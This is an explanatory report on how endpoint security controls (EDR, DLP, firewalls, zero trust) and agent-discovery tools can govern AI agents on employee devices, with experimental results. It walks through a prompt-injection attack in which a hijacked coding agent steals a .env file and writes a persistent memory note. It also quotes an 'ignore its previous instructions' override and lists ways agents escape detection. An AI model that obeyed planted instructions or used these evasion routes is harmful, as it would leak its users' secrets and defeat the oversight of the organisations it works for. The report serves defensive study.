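# Endpoint detection and response, data loss prevention and zero trust as controls for AI agents on employee devices

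## AI agents on employee devices and the controls meant to govern them

An AI agent on an employee's device, or local agent, is software in which a language model works in a loop, choosing actions that tools on the device carry out. The best-known local agents are coding assistants such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Others include desktop assistants, agents built into code editors, and scripts that employees write for themselves. The model often runs in a provider's data centre, but the agent reads files, runs commands and fetches web pages on the device, under the employee's own account.

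Organisations already run security software on employee laptops. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) looks for intruders, data loss prevention (DLP) looks for sensitive files leaving the organisation, endpoint firewalls limit network connections, and zero-trust access controls who can reach company systems. Their designers had malware, careless staff and remote workers in mind. An agent doesn't fit any of these categories well, because it's software that the employee started on purpose and it does things the employee has the right to do.

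The best adoption figures cover software developers. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) cite a security vendor that measured nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments. They also cite a study of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which an estimated 22.2% to 28.7% already used coding agents. They add that the same tools are spreading to analysts, marketers and managers, but give no figure for these groups.

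### How a local agent works

Anthropic documents the loop that its agent Claude Code runs, and other agents work in much the same way. The user types a request. The agent program sends it to the model, along with the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a request for a single action, such as reading a file or running a command. The program carries out the calls and sends the results back to the model, which uses them to choose its next action. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and that reply is the final answer.

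In Anthropic's worked example, a developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first requests a command that runs the tests, and three fail. Next it requests the contents of the file and its tests. On the third pass it edits the file and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth it writes a short summary for the user and stops. Larger jobs can chain dozens of tool calls. A session is the whole run, from the user's first request to the end of the work on it.

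The model in this arrangement produces only text. A program on the laptop turns that text into action, so the action passes through the laptop's operating system, where security software can record it. The reasons for the action are instead in the exchange between the agent and the model.

Each tool result goes back to the model, so when the model is remote, the contents of any file the agent reads will usually leave the laptop as part of the agent's ordinary work. The user's request, the files and the output of commands accumulate in the context window, the text the model works from, until the session grows so long that the agent program summarises the older parts.

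How much of this the user approves depends on a setting. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists auto as the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, so a developer who has never changed the setting probably isn't reading each command before it runs. Some agents also offer hooks, which let an outside program inspect or block an action at certain points in the agent's loop.

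### What the agent can reach

Operating systems normally grant rights to accounts, and a program inherits the rights of the account that started it. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Code's access to the terminal as "Any command you could run". The agent keeps to the project folder at first and asks before it opens files elsewhere, but the agent program itself imposes this limit. Unless someone has added another barrier, the operating system applies only the employee's own permissions.

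Those permissions cover credentials as well as documents and source code. Developers' tools commonly save passwords, access tokens and keys in files on the laptop so that nobody has to type them each time. An agent can read those files or run the tools that use them. If an employee has signed in to a cloud service from the command line, the agent's commands can use that login too.

Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, a post introducing new Microsoft Defender features, describes a laptop whose desktop assistant is linked to a single account at Amazon's cloud service. The assistant has no cloud permissions of its own, but through that account it can reach stored files, virtual machines and an encryption key. The possible damage therefore depends heavily on whose laptop it is. The same assistant is a much smaller worry on a new intern's laptop than on that of an administrator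 who can change the company's live systems.

### MCP servers and the routes to a model

Agents come with some tools built in and can gain others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent. Some servers run on the internet. Many run on the user's own machine, and in the vendor data that Canale and Soulis cite, 50.8% of developers had installed at least one.

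In the Model Context Protocol project's guide to connecting a local server, the user lists the server in a settings file for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant. The entry gives the command that starts the server, the software package to run, and the folders that the server may open. The assistant then starts the server each time it launches. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application requests a list of tools from each server and passes the combined list to the model. When the model selects a tool, the application sends the call to the server that provides it, which runs the tool and returns the result.

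The project's maintainers warn that a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The folder list in the settings file therefore limits access only as well as the server's own code enforces it. Local servers also mean that a running agent often appears from outside as a small group of processes, some of them general-purpose programs such as Python or Node.js that also run a lot of software unrelated to AI.

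Agents can reach their models by several routes, which Canale and Soulis catalogue:

- **Provider.** The agent connects directly to the company that makes the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.
- **Reseller.** A cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock sells access to the same models. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models from many companies through one address.
- **Relay.** A server in the middle passes requests on to a provider, and its operator can give it any domain name.
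- **Model on the device.** Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run a model on the laptop itself, so the exchange with the model produces no outside traffic.

Most agents let the user switch routes by changing a single setting. The address a laptop connects to is therefore weak evidence of which model an employee is using, and a lack of connections doesn't prove that no agent is present. Running the model on the device keeps file contents on the laptop during the agent's normal work, but it doesn't stop the agent from using one of its tools to send them elsewhere.

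### Three cases for the controls to handle

An employee may install or write an agent without approval, usually to get work done faster and often without knowing that a policy exists. Canale and Soulis point out that a working agent fits in a few dozen lines of Python, with no installer and no product name, which is part of why such agents are hard to find. Even if the agent does its job perfectly, company data goes to a provider with which the company has no contract, and nobody can later establish which agent did what. This is also a legal problem under European data protection law, which requires an organisation to know who processes the personal data it holds.

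A mistaken agent is one that the organisation has approved but that does something harmful while carrying out an honest request. For example, a developer might ask an agent to clear out old test records, and the agent might run the deletion on the live database because the saved password happened to be for that database. No attacker or malicious code is involved, and every login is valid. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit. Anthropic says this doesn't extend to remote systems such as databases and deployments, where a mistake is likely to do the most damage.

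An attacker can hijack an approved agent through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message, and the agent reads them and follows them as if they had come from the user.

A measure that works for one case can be useless for another. A list of approved tools addresses unapproved agents, but not an approved agent that makes a mistake or is taken over by an attacker. A detector of hidden instructions may catch a hijacking, but it won't catch an agent that has misunderstood its task, because there are no hidden instructions to find.

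### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. In one example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV, and the model may well comply.

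Security staff tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that the database engine handles commands and data separately and never treats a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process marks one sentence as an instruction and another as material to read. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to the real instructions or by labeling outside content as data, but David C expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

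The article instead compares the agent to a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. On a laptop, the attacker may have no account or password, only the ability to put text on a web page, but the agent has the employee's account. When the agent opens a file on the attacker's behalf, the operating system allows it because the account has the right to open that file. The check works properly, but it can't establish who originated the request.

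Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises planning as though the attacker had direct access to every tool the agent can use. The article favors safeguards that limit what the system can do, and that don't depend on a language model, over filters that try to keep malicious text out. It also cites a design rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An agent running with the employee's full permissions doesn't meet this rule. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an agent that had just read a public web page from opening the employee's private files.

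EDR, DLP, firewalls and zero-trust access operate outside the model, so hidden text that manipulates the model doesn't automatically affect them. But they may not be able to distinguish a hijacked agent from one working normally.

### The example: a documentation page and a file of secrets

Microsoft illustrates prompt injection with a coding agent that opens a project's documentation. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to read the local .env file and post its contents to an outside address. A .env file is a plain text file in which developers keep a project's settings, often including its passwords and keys. Broken down according to the agent loop, the attack has eight steps:

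1. The user asks the agent a question about the project.
2. The agent sends the question to the model, and the model requests a tool call that fetches the documentation page.
3. The agent fetches the page. Its text, including the hidden instructions, becomes the tool result.
4. The agent sends the result to the model, which treats the hidden text as an instruction.
5. The model requests a tool call that reads the .env file, and the agent opens the file with the user's permissions.
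6. The agent sends the contents of the file to the model as another tool result.
7. The model requests a tool call that posts the contents to the outside address.
8. The agent, or a program that it starts, opens a connection and sends the secrets to the attacker's server.

Microsoft says Defender stops the attack before step 5 by inspecting the tool result, finding the injection and blocking the action.

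If the model is remote, the secrets leave the laptop for the model provider's servers at step 6, before the attacker receives anything. If the model runs on the device, they leave only at step 8. The model could also request a single command that both reads the file and posts it, which merges steps 5, 7 and 8 and skips step 6. The user might get a chance to object, but perhaps a late one. Claude Code's manual mode asks before file edits and shell commands, but an agent can read a file in the project folder without doing either, so the user might not be asked anything until step 7.

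### Four controls and where they sit

Some in the security industry doubt that existing tools suit this job. *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot* (Underhill, 2026) reports the view of Josh McCarthy, chief product officer at the security company Arms Cyber, that DLP and network monitoring follow data across networks and cloud applications and so miss AI that works entirely on the device. He adds that EDR looks for malicious behaviour and reveals little about legitimate, signed AI software. A security vendor has an interest in finding gaps, and the article offers no measurements. But the complaint is a reasonable place to start, because it rests on what each tool was designed to do.

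**Endpoint detection and response (EDR)** is software on a device that records process, file and network activity, raises alerts, and can stop a process or isolate the device from the network. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a memorandum from the White House budget office, told US federal agencies to adopt it. The memorandum lists the threats EDR should help with: malware that keeps changing its form to avoid recognition, long-running intrusions by capable attackers, and phishing. EDR works at the level of the operating system, underneath the agent. It can detect the agent's activity when a tool call starts a process, opens a file or makes a connection, which happens in steps 3, 5 and 8 of the example. The steps in between are text passing between the agent and the model.

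**Data loss prevention** (DLP) is software that recognises sensitive data and blocks or records its movement to places where it should not go. Liu and Kuhn (2010), in *Data Loss Prevention*, wrote that companies kept leaking personal and corporate data that customers and regulators expected them to protect, and risked lawsuits and damage to their reputations. According to Microsoft's *Explore Endpoint data loss prevention*, the version that runs on laptops is meant to monitor what users do with items the organisation has classified as sensitive, and to prevent them from sharing those items by accident. A typical case is an employee who tries to upload a confidential file to a cloud service on the company's restricted list. DLP therefore acts at the points where data leaves for another destination. In the example, the obvious point is step 8. Data also leaves at step 6 when the model is remote,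 but that step is also how the agent does its ordinary work.

**An endpoint firewall** is a set of rules on the device that decide which programs may open which network connections. The 2009 *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes firewalls for individual computers as a further layer behind the company's main one. They protect a laptop from incoming attacks, including when it is away from the office, and they limit the spread of malware from an infected machine and the use of unauthorised software such as file-sharing programs. Many can work from a list of permitted applications, for example letting the browser contact web servers and the mail program send mail, and refusing everything else. The firewall checks connections as they leave the laptop, so it applies when the agent fetches the page at step 3, at step 8, and whenever the agent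 contacts a remote model. It can't read encrypted content, so it relies mainly on which program is connecting and where to.

**Zero-trust access** means deciding whether to allow each request to a resource based on identity, device state and policy, and never on network location alone. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) explains it as a response to remote work, personal devices and cloud services. Companies used to guard the edge of their network and trust whatever was inside, so an attacker who got in could move around freely. Under zero trust, a policy engine decides whether to allow each request, and an enforcement point in front of the resource applies the decision. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind the enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where staff trust everyone because they have all passed the security check. They want that area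 to be as small as possible because the enforcement point can't apply further policy to what happens inside it.

Of the four controls, zero-trust access is the furthest from the agent. It protects the company's own systems, which don't include the attacker's server in step 8, so the secrets can reach that server without a zero-trust decision. The control matters if the attacker then tries the stolen passwords on a company system, or if the agent itself requests something from one. The agent's request would come from a healthy company laptop and under the employee's name.

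## Finding which agents are on a device

An organisation has to know that an agent exists before it can approve or restrict the agent, or investigate what it did. Security vendors call the search for agents discovery. This is the main way to deal with unapproved agents, and it produces a list of agents that the other controls can use.

Discovery software compares traces on the device, such as running programs and settings files, with a catalogue of known agents and model services. It typically reports which user has which agent on which laptop. It can miss an agent that leaves few traces or isn't in the catalogue.

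### Nine classes of agent and six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis divide the agents found on company laptops into nine classes:

- command-line coding agents, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI
- desktop agents, such as Claude Desktop
- code editors built around AI, such as Cursor
- extensions that add an agent to an ordinary code editor, such as Cline
- programs that run models on the device, such as Ollama
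- AI browsers and browser extensions, such as Perplexity Comet
- code libraries for building agents, such as CrewAI
- home-made agents, usually short scripts
- supporting software, such as MCP servers and relays

The classes overlap. Claude Code, for example, can run inside a code editor and start its own MCP servers. The important difference for detection is how fully the agent is packaged as a product. A desktop application has a publisher, an installer and its own folders, while a home-made agent may be only a Python script.

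Canale and Soulis also sort the evidence into six layers. The table compares what they found for Claude Code and for a short Python script on the same Windows workstation.

| Layer | What a detector can read | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | File name, install path, publisher's signature | claude.exe at a known path | Nothing specific, only python.exe |
| Running processes | Command lines, parent and child processes | Runs two command shells | Runs one command shell |
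| Network | Open connections and the service at the other end | Connected to Anthropic | Connected to Anthropic |
| Installation | Records of installed programs, extensions and packages | Editor extension, software package, launcher | Nothing |
| Configuration | Settings folders, lists of MCP servers, model addresses | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
| History | Windows' records of past programs, dates on history folders | Recent activity in its project history | Nothing |

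The script leaves evidence in two layers, and both traces disappear when it stops. Claude Code's installation, configuration and history remain on the disk after the user closes it, so a scan at any time can find them. The software inventory in an EDR product finds only some agents because it relies on software identity and installation records. It can list Claude Code but not the script, and it doesn't show whether anyone uses the tools it lists.

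Configuration files can show that an agent is present and what it connects to. Claude Desktop, Cursor and several other agents keep their lists of MCP servers in known places in the user's profile. Some agents also read a list stored in a project folder, but the catalogue that Canale and Soulis tested didn't cover those lists. A script can also leave configuration evidence if its author stores the model's address in a Windows setting instead of the code.

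### Behavioural twins

EDR products have long caught unknown malware by its behaviour, and they might find unknown agents the same way. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages. A simple rule could flag any Python or similar process that has an encrypted web connection and has started a command shell.

Agents are hard to identify because ordinary development work looks the same. The common package installer npm, for example, downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs installation scripts in a shell. Code editors and administrators' scripts do similar things. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they behave identically but differ in what they are or what they connect to. An agent script that polls a model and the same script polling a package index would be one such pair.

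They describe a running program *p* by the pair

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)).

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour, which includes its tree of processes, its file activity, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Its identity, ι(p), covers anything that names a product or service, such as a publisher, a package name or the host at the other end of a connection. Programs *a* and *b* are twins when β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector *f* that uses only β must give both the same answer, so

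f(a) = f(b).

If *a* is an agent and *b* isn't, the detector either misses *a* or wrongly flags *b*.

This follows from the definitions and applies only to exact twins. Real agents and real automation differ in ways that a more detailed behavioural detector could use. For example, models tend to send answers in a stream of small pieces, and an agent often runs its next command just after an answer ends. Canale and Soulis accept that their argument doesn't rule out such detectors, and they cite AgentPrint, a research system that identified which agent had produced a sample of encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 is perfect. Timing and volume evidently carry some information, although AgentPrint's method needs trained models and a place on the network to capture the traffic.

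The *i³ Threat Advisory* from DTEX, which sells software for monitoring insider risk, recommends several richer signals, including sudden bursts of new processes, network requests at regular intervals, and activity on a machine whose user seems idle. The advisory gives no error rates, but it warns that its broadest keyword search produces more false positives, and it says one of its indicators should be more precise on non-developers' machines. That seems right, because an accountant's laptop should have far less legitimate activity that looks like an agent's than a programmer's laptop does.

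A connection to a model service is not enough to identify a program as an agent, because simple chat programs make the same connection. Canale and Soulis therefore classify a process as a probable agent only if it connects to a model service and also has a shell or similar program among its child or grandchild processes.

### How Agent Detector works

Canale and Soulis built this rule into Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows. It runs every hour under SYSTEM, the account Windows uses for its own services, so it can inspect every user's processes. It collects data on running processes, open connections, installed tools, relevant settings and programs that ran earlier. It never reads prompts or file contents and never blocks anything.

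The program compares this evidence with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for model services and related sites. It then produces one finding for each tool and user, with a confidence level and a status: active, recently used, installed, or only present as leftovers from an earlier installation. An install path or a verified publisher's signature gives high confidence, while an executable's name or its behaviour gives medium confidence.

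Identifying the service at the other end of a connection is the hardest part. Windows records which process owns each connection and the IP address it goes to, but not the destination's name. Agent Detector has two ways to turn that address into a name.

Some providers, including Anthropic, publish a range of IP addresses that they use only for their models. A connection to such a range at any time is good evidence that the device is using that provider's models. Many other providers use a content-delivery network, a shared set of servers that also carries unrelated websites, so the address alone proves little.

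For those providers, Agent Detector uses the Windows domain name system (DNS) cache. When a program looks up a name such as api.openai.com, Windows briefly stores the address that DNS returns. The detector searches the cache for model services and checks whether any of their addresses match an open connection. Other sites may share the address, so a match gives only low confidence, and the detector counts the program as an agent only if it also runs a shell.

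### The test and its results

The researchers tested Agent Detector on one Windows 11 laptop with 12 synthetic agents, written in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Most ran a harmless shell command at regular intervals and contacted a real model service with an invalid key, so no model answered. Others used a relay, an MCP server, an automated browser or a stand-in for a local model.

They also ran nine harmless workloads. Three used the same scripts as the agents but connected to two package indexes and a Microsoft business service. Five were ordinary developer tasks, such as installing a package or building a program. The ninth was a script that ran the version-control tool git repeatedly and had inherited a setting containing a model's address.

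Each trial ran for 8 seconds before a 24-second observation period, in which Agent Detector scanned three times. The researchers repeated the whole set five times and counted the majority result. They compared Agent Detector with a detector that matched only the file names of catalogued products, and with two structural rules. The narrow rule flagged Python, Node.js and similar programs that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among their child or grandchild processes. The broad rule applied the same test to any program.

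| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product file names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
| Narrow structural rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Broad structural rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |

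Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents, and recall is the share of agents that the detector found. Both structural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. They missed the agent that used a model on the device and had no outside connection, and the agent that controlled a browser instead of a shell. Among the laptop's ordinary software, the broad rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows file manager.

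These results support the argument about twins, but they don't establish how the detectors would perform across a company. The intervals overlap, and the rules' false positive rate depends heavily on the researchers' decision to include three twins among the nine workloads. Each rule flagged one of the other six. Agent Detector raised no false alarms in nine trials, but by the same statistical method, that result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 34%. This calculation also assumes that the nine workloads were a random sample of normal work, which they weren't.

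Canale and Soulis also corrected the program after seeing some of these trials. An early version wrongly flagged the git script, and the next version missed all four agents whose providers used a shared content-delivery network because it searched the DNS cache incorrectly. The researchers fixed both problems and reused the same trials, so those five results show that the fixes worked but provide little evidence of how the program would perform on new cases.

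Two of the 12 agents appeared in only three of the five runs. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12. The one it missed connected only intermittently, and the researchers traced the miss to scan timing, not to the change in rights.

Packaged products were easier to detect. On the laptop, which had real AI tools on it, Agent Detector's results matched those of a separate inventory script for all nine entries checked, including leftovers from three tools the owner had removed. But the two programs read similar sources, so they could both miss the same tools.

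### Timing and blind spots

Most of the synthetic agents kept a connection and a shell open throughout, and the scans began seconds after the agents started. Conditions will usually be less favorable for an hourly scan of a real laptop, so the researchers ran two further experiments on timing.

The first test measured how long the DNS cache remained useful. They started agents that each held one connection open to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq, scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes, and did this three times. All 12 connections stayed open to the end, but Agent Detector couldn't identify any of them after 295 seconds, because Windows had discarded the stored name and an agent with an open connection doesn't need to look it up again. OpenAI's entries lasted at most a minute, and in one repetition the detector never identified the OpenAI connection.

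An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that holds a single long connection to one of these services, unless the agent leaves other evidence. Agents that keep reconnecting are easier to catch because each new connection can trigger another lookup. When the researchers closed the connections after each call, 25 of the 31 scans that found a connected agent also identified the service.

In the second experiment, an agent called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. The researchers scanned it 40 times at random moments. Agent Detector found it in 15 scans, or 38%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 54%. Only 4 scans found both the connection and a shell. The detector needs both when the service is behind a shared content-delivery network, so the detection rate there would have been closer to one in ten.

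A low detection rate per scan matters less for an agent in daily use. If each hourly scan had an independent 38% chance of detecting the agent, three scans during working hours would find it about three times in four. But a script that someone runs once for ten minutes has only about a one-in-six chance of running during an hourly scan at all.

Agent Detector completely missed a script that ran for five seconds and ended before the scan. It also missed an agent that reached its model through a relay written into its code, because nothing identified the relay as a model service. It found nothing inside WSL 2, the Windows feature that runs Linux in a small virtual machine, because Windows doesn't list that machine's processes and connections with its own. A user could hide an agent in any of these ways or, with administrator rights, turn off the scan. Canale and Soulis didn't design the program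 to stop such a user, but they suggest treating a missing scan report as a warning.

Continuous recording could catch short-lived scripts that would otherwise be missed. EDR software can record that a process looked up a model service and then started a shell, even if both events took only a second. Canale and Soulis recommend continuous recording as a complement but didn't test it.

Containers, which package a program with its own isolated environment, pose a problem similar to WSL 2's. DTEX reports that its sensor can't see inside them. But in its tests, some agents in containers were easier to detect than agents running directly on the laptop, because the sensor could see the programs that started and managed the container. OpenClaw, a personal agent that can take instructions through messaging apps, may run directly on the device as one long-lived process that starts few shells, so there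 is less activity to detect.

### Microsoft Defender's inventory of agents

Many companies already run Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, an EDR product that now includes agent discovery. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) announced at the end of October that the feature had left preview. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a feed that republishes vendors' notes, lists support for Windows and macOS, with discovery inside WSL still in preview. Microsoft extended Defender itself to Linux in December for desktops, but the October note on agent discovery doesn't mention Linux desktops.

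Discovery starts automatically on devices that meet Microsoft's requirements: enrolment in Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's antivirus running in active mode, up-to-date software and a Plan 2 licence. According to the June documentation, customers in government clouds don't have the feature.

Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. Microsoft explains that if one person runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory shows one agent. According to the documentation that Canale and Soulis quote, Defender identifies agents that run as their own process when it observes that process running.

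For each agent, the inventory shows the version, the process, the user, the device and when Defender first saw it. It also lists the local and remote MCP servers in the agent's configuration and shows whether the agent is set to act without asking the user for approval. An agent with that setting on an administrator's laptop is a sensible place to begin a review. Security staff can also trace which important systems an agent could reach through its user's accounts. The inventory shows only possible access, so an agent may never have used a server listed in its configuration.

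In June, Microsoft said that discovery did not raise alerts by itself. Security teams can write their own rules to raise them. Shteinberg's example is a rule that raises an alert when a new agent with a risky configuration appears on a highly privileged user's device.

The number of agents that Defender recognises has grown quickly. Microsoft (2026) announced on 1 May that the feature would start with OpenClaw alone. By 2 June, Shteinberg reported more than 20 types, including Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, ChatGPT Desktop and Ollama. KIberblick's *Microsoft* (2026), a German trade report, gave the figure as 60 in October. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises coverage of Microsoft's November conference, gives the same number for Windows and says that Microsoft is raising it to 65.

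Even recognising 65 types of agent wouldn't cover one that an employee wrote last week. Canale and Soulis found no method in Microsoft's documentation for detecting agents without a product name. Defender is a good way to find popular tools, and it takes almost no effort for a company that already has the right licence, but an empty inventory doesn't mean that a laptop has no agents.

### Keeping the catalogue current

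Agent Detector and Defender both depend on someone keeping a catalogue up to date. Canale and Soulis compare this to maintaining an antivirus program's list of known malware. Vendors rename products, move folders and add addresses, and new agents appear between releases. OpenClaw, for example, appeared after the researchers had designed their catalogue, and the version they tested has no entry for it, so only the general rules can detect it.

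Existing entries can also become wrong. Agent Detector once reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line agent on a laptop that didn't have it. The agent's settings folder had been a reliable sign until GitHub Copilot's software for the VS Code editor started using the same folder. An earlier catalogue also lacked one of the address ranges that Anthropic publishes, so connections to Anthropic's service could have gone undetected.

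Microsoft maintains the list of agents that Defender can detect, so customers have to wait for Microsoft to add new ones. A company that uses an open-source detector can add agents itself, but somebody has to watch for changes. Either way, the company must keep its own list of approved agents, because no vendor can know which ones it permits.

### Silent discovery or a notice to the user

Microsoft's guidance on deploying discovery in Defender, as quoted by Canale and Soulis, says that "end users are not notified or affected." Agent Detector, by contrast, opens a window that lists the agents it found, marks each one as approved or not, and links to the company's AI policy. The employee has to tick a box to dismiss the window, and it returns after every scan while any unapproved agent remains.

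The case for a notice depends on why people use unapproved agents. If most don't know the rules, telling them about the policy and the approved alternatives may solve the problem. Silent discovery gives the security team a list of agents but tells employees nothing. Canale and Soulis also argue that blocking agents before the company understands how people use them can lead people to use them on personal devices, where the company sees even less.

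The notice creates a record that the user accepted the policy, but this is weak evidence because any process running under the user's account, including the agent, can write the same record. Canale and Soulis suggest that a protected channel back to the part of the program that runs as SYSTEM would make the evidence stronger.

Not notifying employees has practical advantages. A false positive sent only to the security team takes an analyst a few minutes to review, while a notice would interrupt an employee who has done nothing wrong. Employees who see a notice every hour could also learn to dismiss it without reading it. If the company suspects deliberate misuse, a notice would warn the person under investigation.

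Canale and Soulis recommend starting with a pilot group and showing no notices, so that the company can first measure false alarms and complete its list of approved tools. The company should still tell staff about the monitoring, since some countries require employers to do so in advance. After the pilot, showing notices seems the better default for ordinary unapproved use, though probably less often than every hour. The researchers haven't yet run a field study, so they can't say how often notices should appear or whether the notices change what employees do.

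## What endpoint detection and response can see and stop

EDR records what agents do on a laptop, whereas an inventory only lists them. EDR can also stop a program while it's running.

### From event to response

EDR uses a sensor, a program that runs constantly on the laptop with high privileges. The sensor records when one program starts another, including the command line and the account used. It also records file changes and connections to other computers.

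The sensor, or a central service that receives its records, then scores these events. Some rules match a single thing, such as a file known to be malware. Others match a sequence, such as a word processor opening a command shell that then downloads a program. Many products also use statistical models to score how unusual the activity is. A high enough score raises an alert, and an analyst looks at the surrounding events and decides whether the activity is harmless. If it isn't, the analyst can stop the process or isolate the laptop, which cuts off its network connections. Products can also take these steps automatically, though a wrong decision interrupts someone's work.

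The claim that EDR doesn't work on agents could mean that the sensor misses the activity, that the scoring can't separate good activity from bad, or that the response comes too late. The evidence for each of these claims is quite different.

### The .env theft as a sensor records it

In the running example, hidden text on a documentation page makes a coding agent read a project's .env file and post the secrets to an attacker. For each step, the table shows what a sensor could record and an innocent event that would leave nearly the same record.

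| Step | Possible record | Innocent event with a similar record |
|---|---|---|
| 3: the agent fetches the page | A connection to the documentation site | A developer looks up how a library works |
| 5: the agent reads the secrets | The agent opens .env | The project's own program loads its settings |
| 2, 4 and 6: the agent sends text to the model | An encrypted connection to the model provider | Any request in any session |
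| 8: the agent posts the secrets | A connection to an outside address, perhaps from a newly started program | A developer tests a web service |

Steps 1 and 7 are only text, so they leave no separate record. Step 5 may be missing too, because programs open files so often that sensors commonly keep records of file changes but discard most records of reads.

EDR has its best chance of catching the attack at step 8. If the attacker's server is already on a list of malicious addresses, an ordinary rule will catch the connection. An attacker can avoid this by using a new address or a popular file-sharing service. A stricter rule could flag any process that opens a .env file and then contacts an address new to the company, which would catch the theft if the sensor keeps a record of file reads. The same rule would also flag a developer who connects a project to a payment company's test server for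 the first time, because the program has to read its key from .env to connect.

The record is more useful once somebody knows about the leak. An analyst can use it to trace the upload to the agent and the employee's session, and to check where else the agent connected. The hidden instructions won't be in it, so finding them requires a record of the agent's prompts and tool calls.

An agent's mistakes are even harder to spot. When an agent deletes records from the live database instead of the test one, the sensor records a database program making a connection that the developer makes every day. The deletion command may appear on the command line, but the same command would have been correct on the test database.

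EDR can do more about unapproved agents, because the decision to block one depends only on which program is running. CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, sells Falcon Guardian, a product for controlling agents. SiliconANGLE reports that administrators can list the agents allowed on a device and that the product blocks the rest. Presumably it can only block what it recognises as an agent, so a home-made Python script poses the same problem here as it does for discovery.

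### Is EDR blind to agents?

Several security companies now say that EDR cannot see what agents do. In an interview, *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’* (Alspach, 2026), SentinelOne's chief product officer said that agents' actions happen inside the agent platforms, so "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs." SentinelOne had just launched Singularity Agentic Detection and Response. Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) makes a similar claim without offering measurements, and recommends the company's own Agentic Endpoint Security.

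Corde's account of the new product partly undercuts the claim. The product combines SentinelOne's existing EDR sensor with technology from Prompt Security, which SentinelOne bought. Corde says rivals that monitor agents only through the network miss what an agent does to files and the operating system, and that only EDR vendors or others with a permanent program on the device can monitor agents properly. If so, an EDR sensor records much of what agents do. It lacks the prompt, so it cannot connect what the user asked for to what the agent did.

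The recording also has gaps. Corde describes Claude on a laptop as a full virtual machine, and a sensor outside that machine may miss what happens inside it, as discovery tools do with WSL 2.

CrowdStrike takes almost the opposite position on visibility. In March, CrowdStrike (2026) called the endpoint the "epicenter" of AI security. It later said that the endpoint gives complete visibility of what agents execute, but in the same material it called agents' behaviour "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity." CrowdStrike also has a product to sell, and *AI detection and response emerges as a security category* (Villamil, 2026) reports that its president, Michael Sentonas, wants AI detection and response to become its own category, as EDR did.

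The vendors disagree about how much EDR records, but they agree that an agent's harmful actions can look like its normal ones. Palo Alto Networks, for example, warns about trusted tools that do untrusted things. In these statements, none of the companies says how often a detector confuses harmful actions with normal ones.

### An experiment on agents' own files

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, measured this for one type of attack. Many agents keep files of memories from earlier work, standing instructions and settings that shape how they behave in later sessions. The researchers call these files the agent's self-state. A hijacked agent can alter them so that the attack continues in later sessions. In the .env example, the hidden text could also tell the agent to write in its memory that it should post the settings file every time it works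 on the project.

Agents also change these files for legitimate reasons, such as recording a user's preferred code style in a memory file. The operating system cannot always distinguish such a note from a malicious one.

Two such notes are behavioural twins, so a detector that receives only the account, the file, the kind of operation and the change in file size cannot tell them apart. Chen and colleagues don't claim that every attack has a legitimate match. A detector with access to the file's contents or the agent's current task could distinguish some matching pairs.

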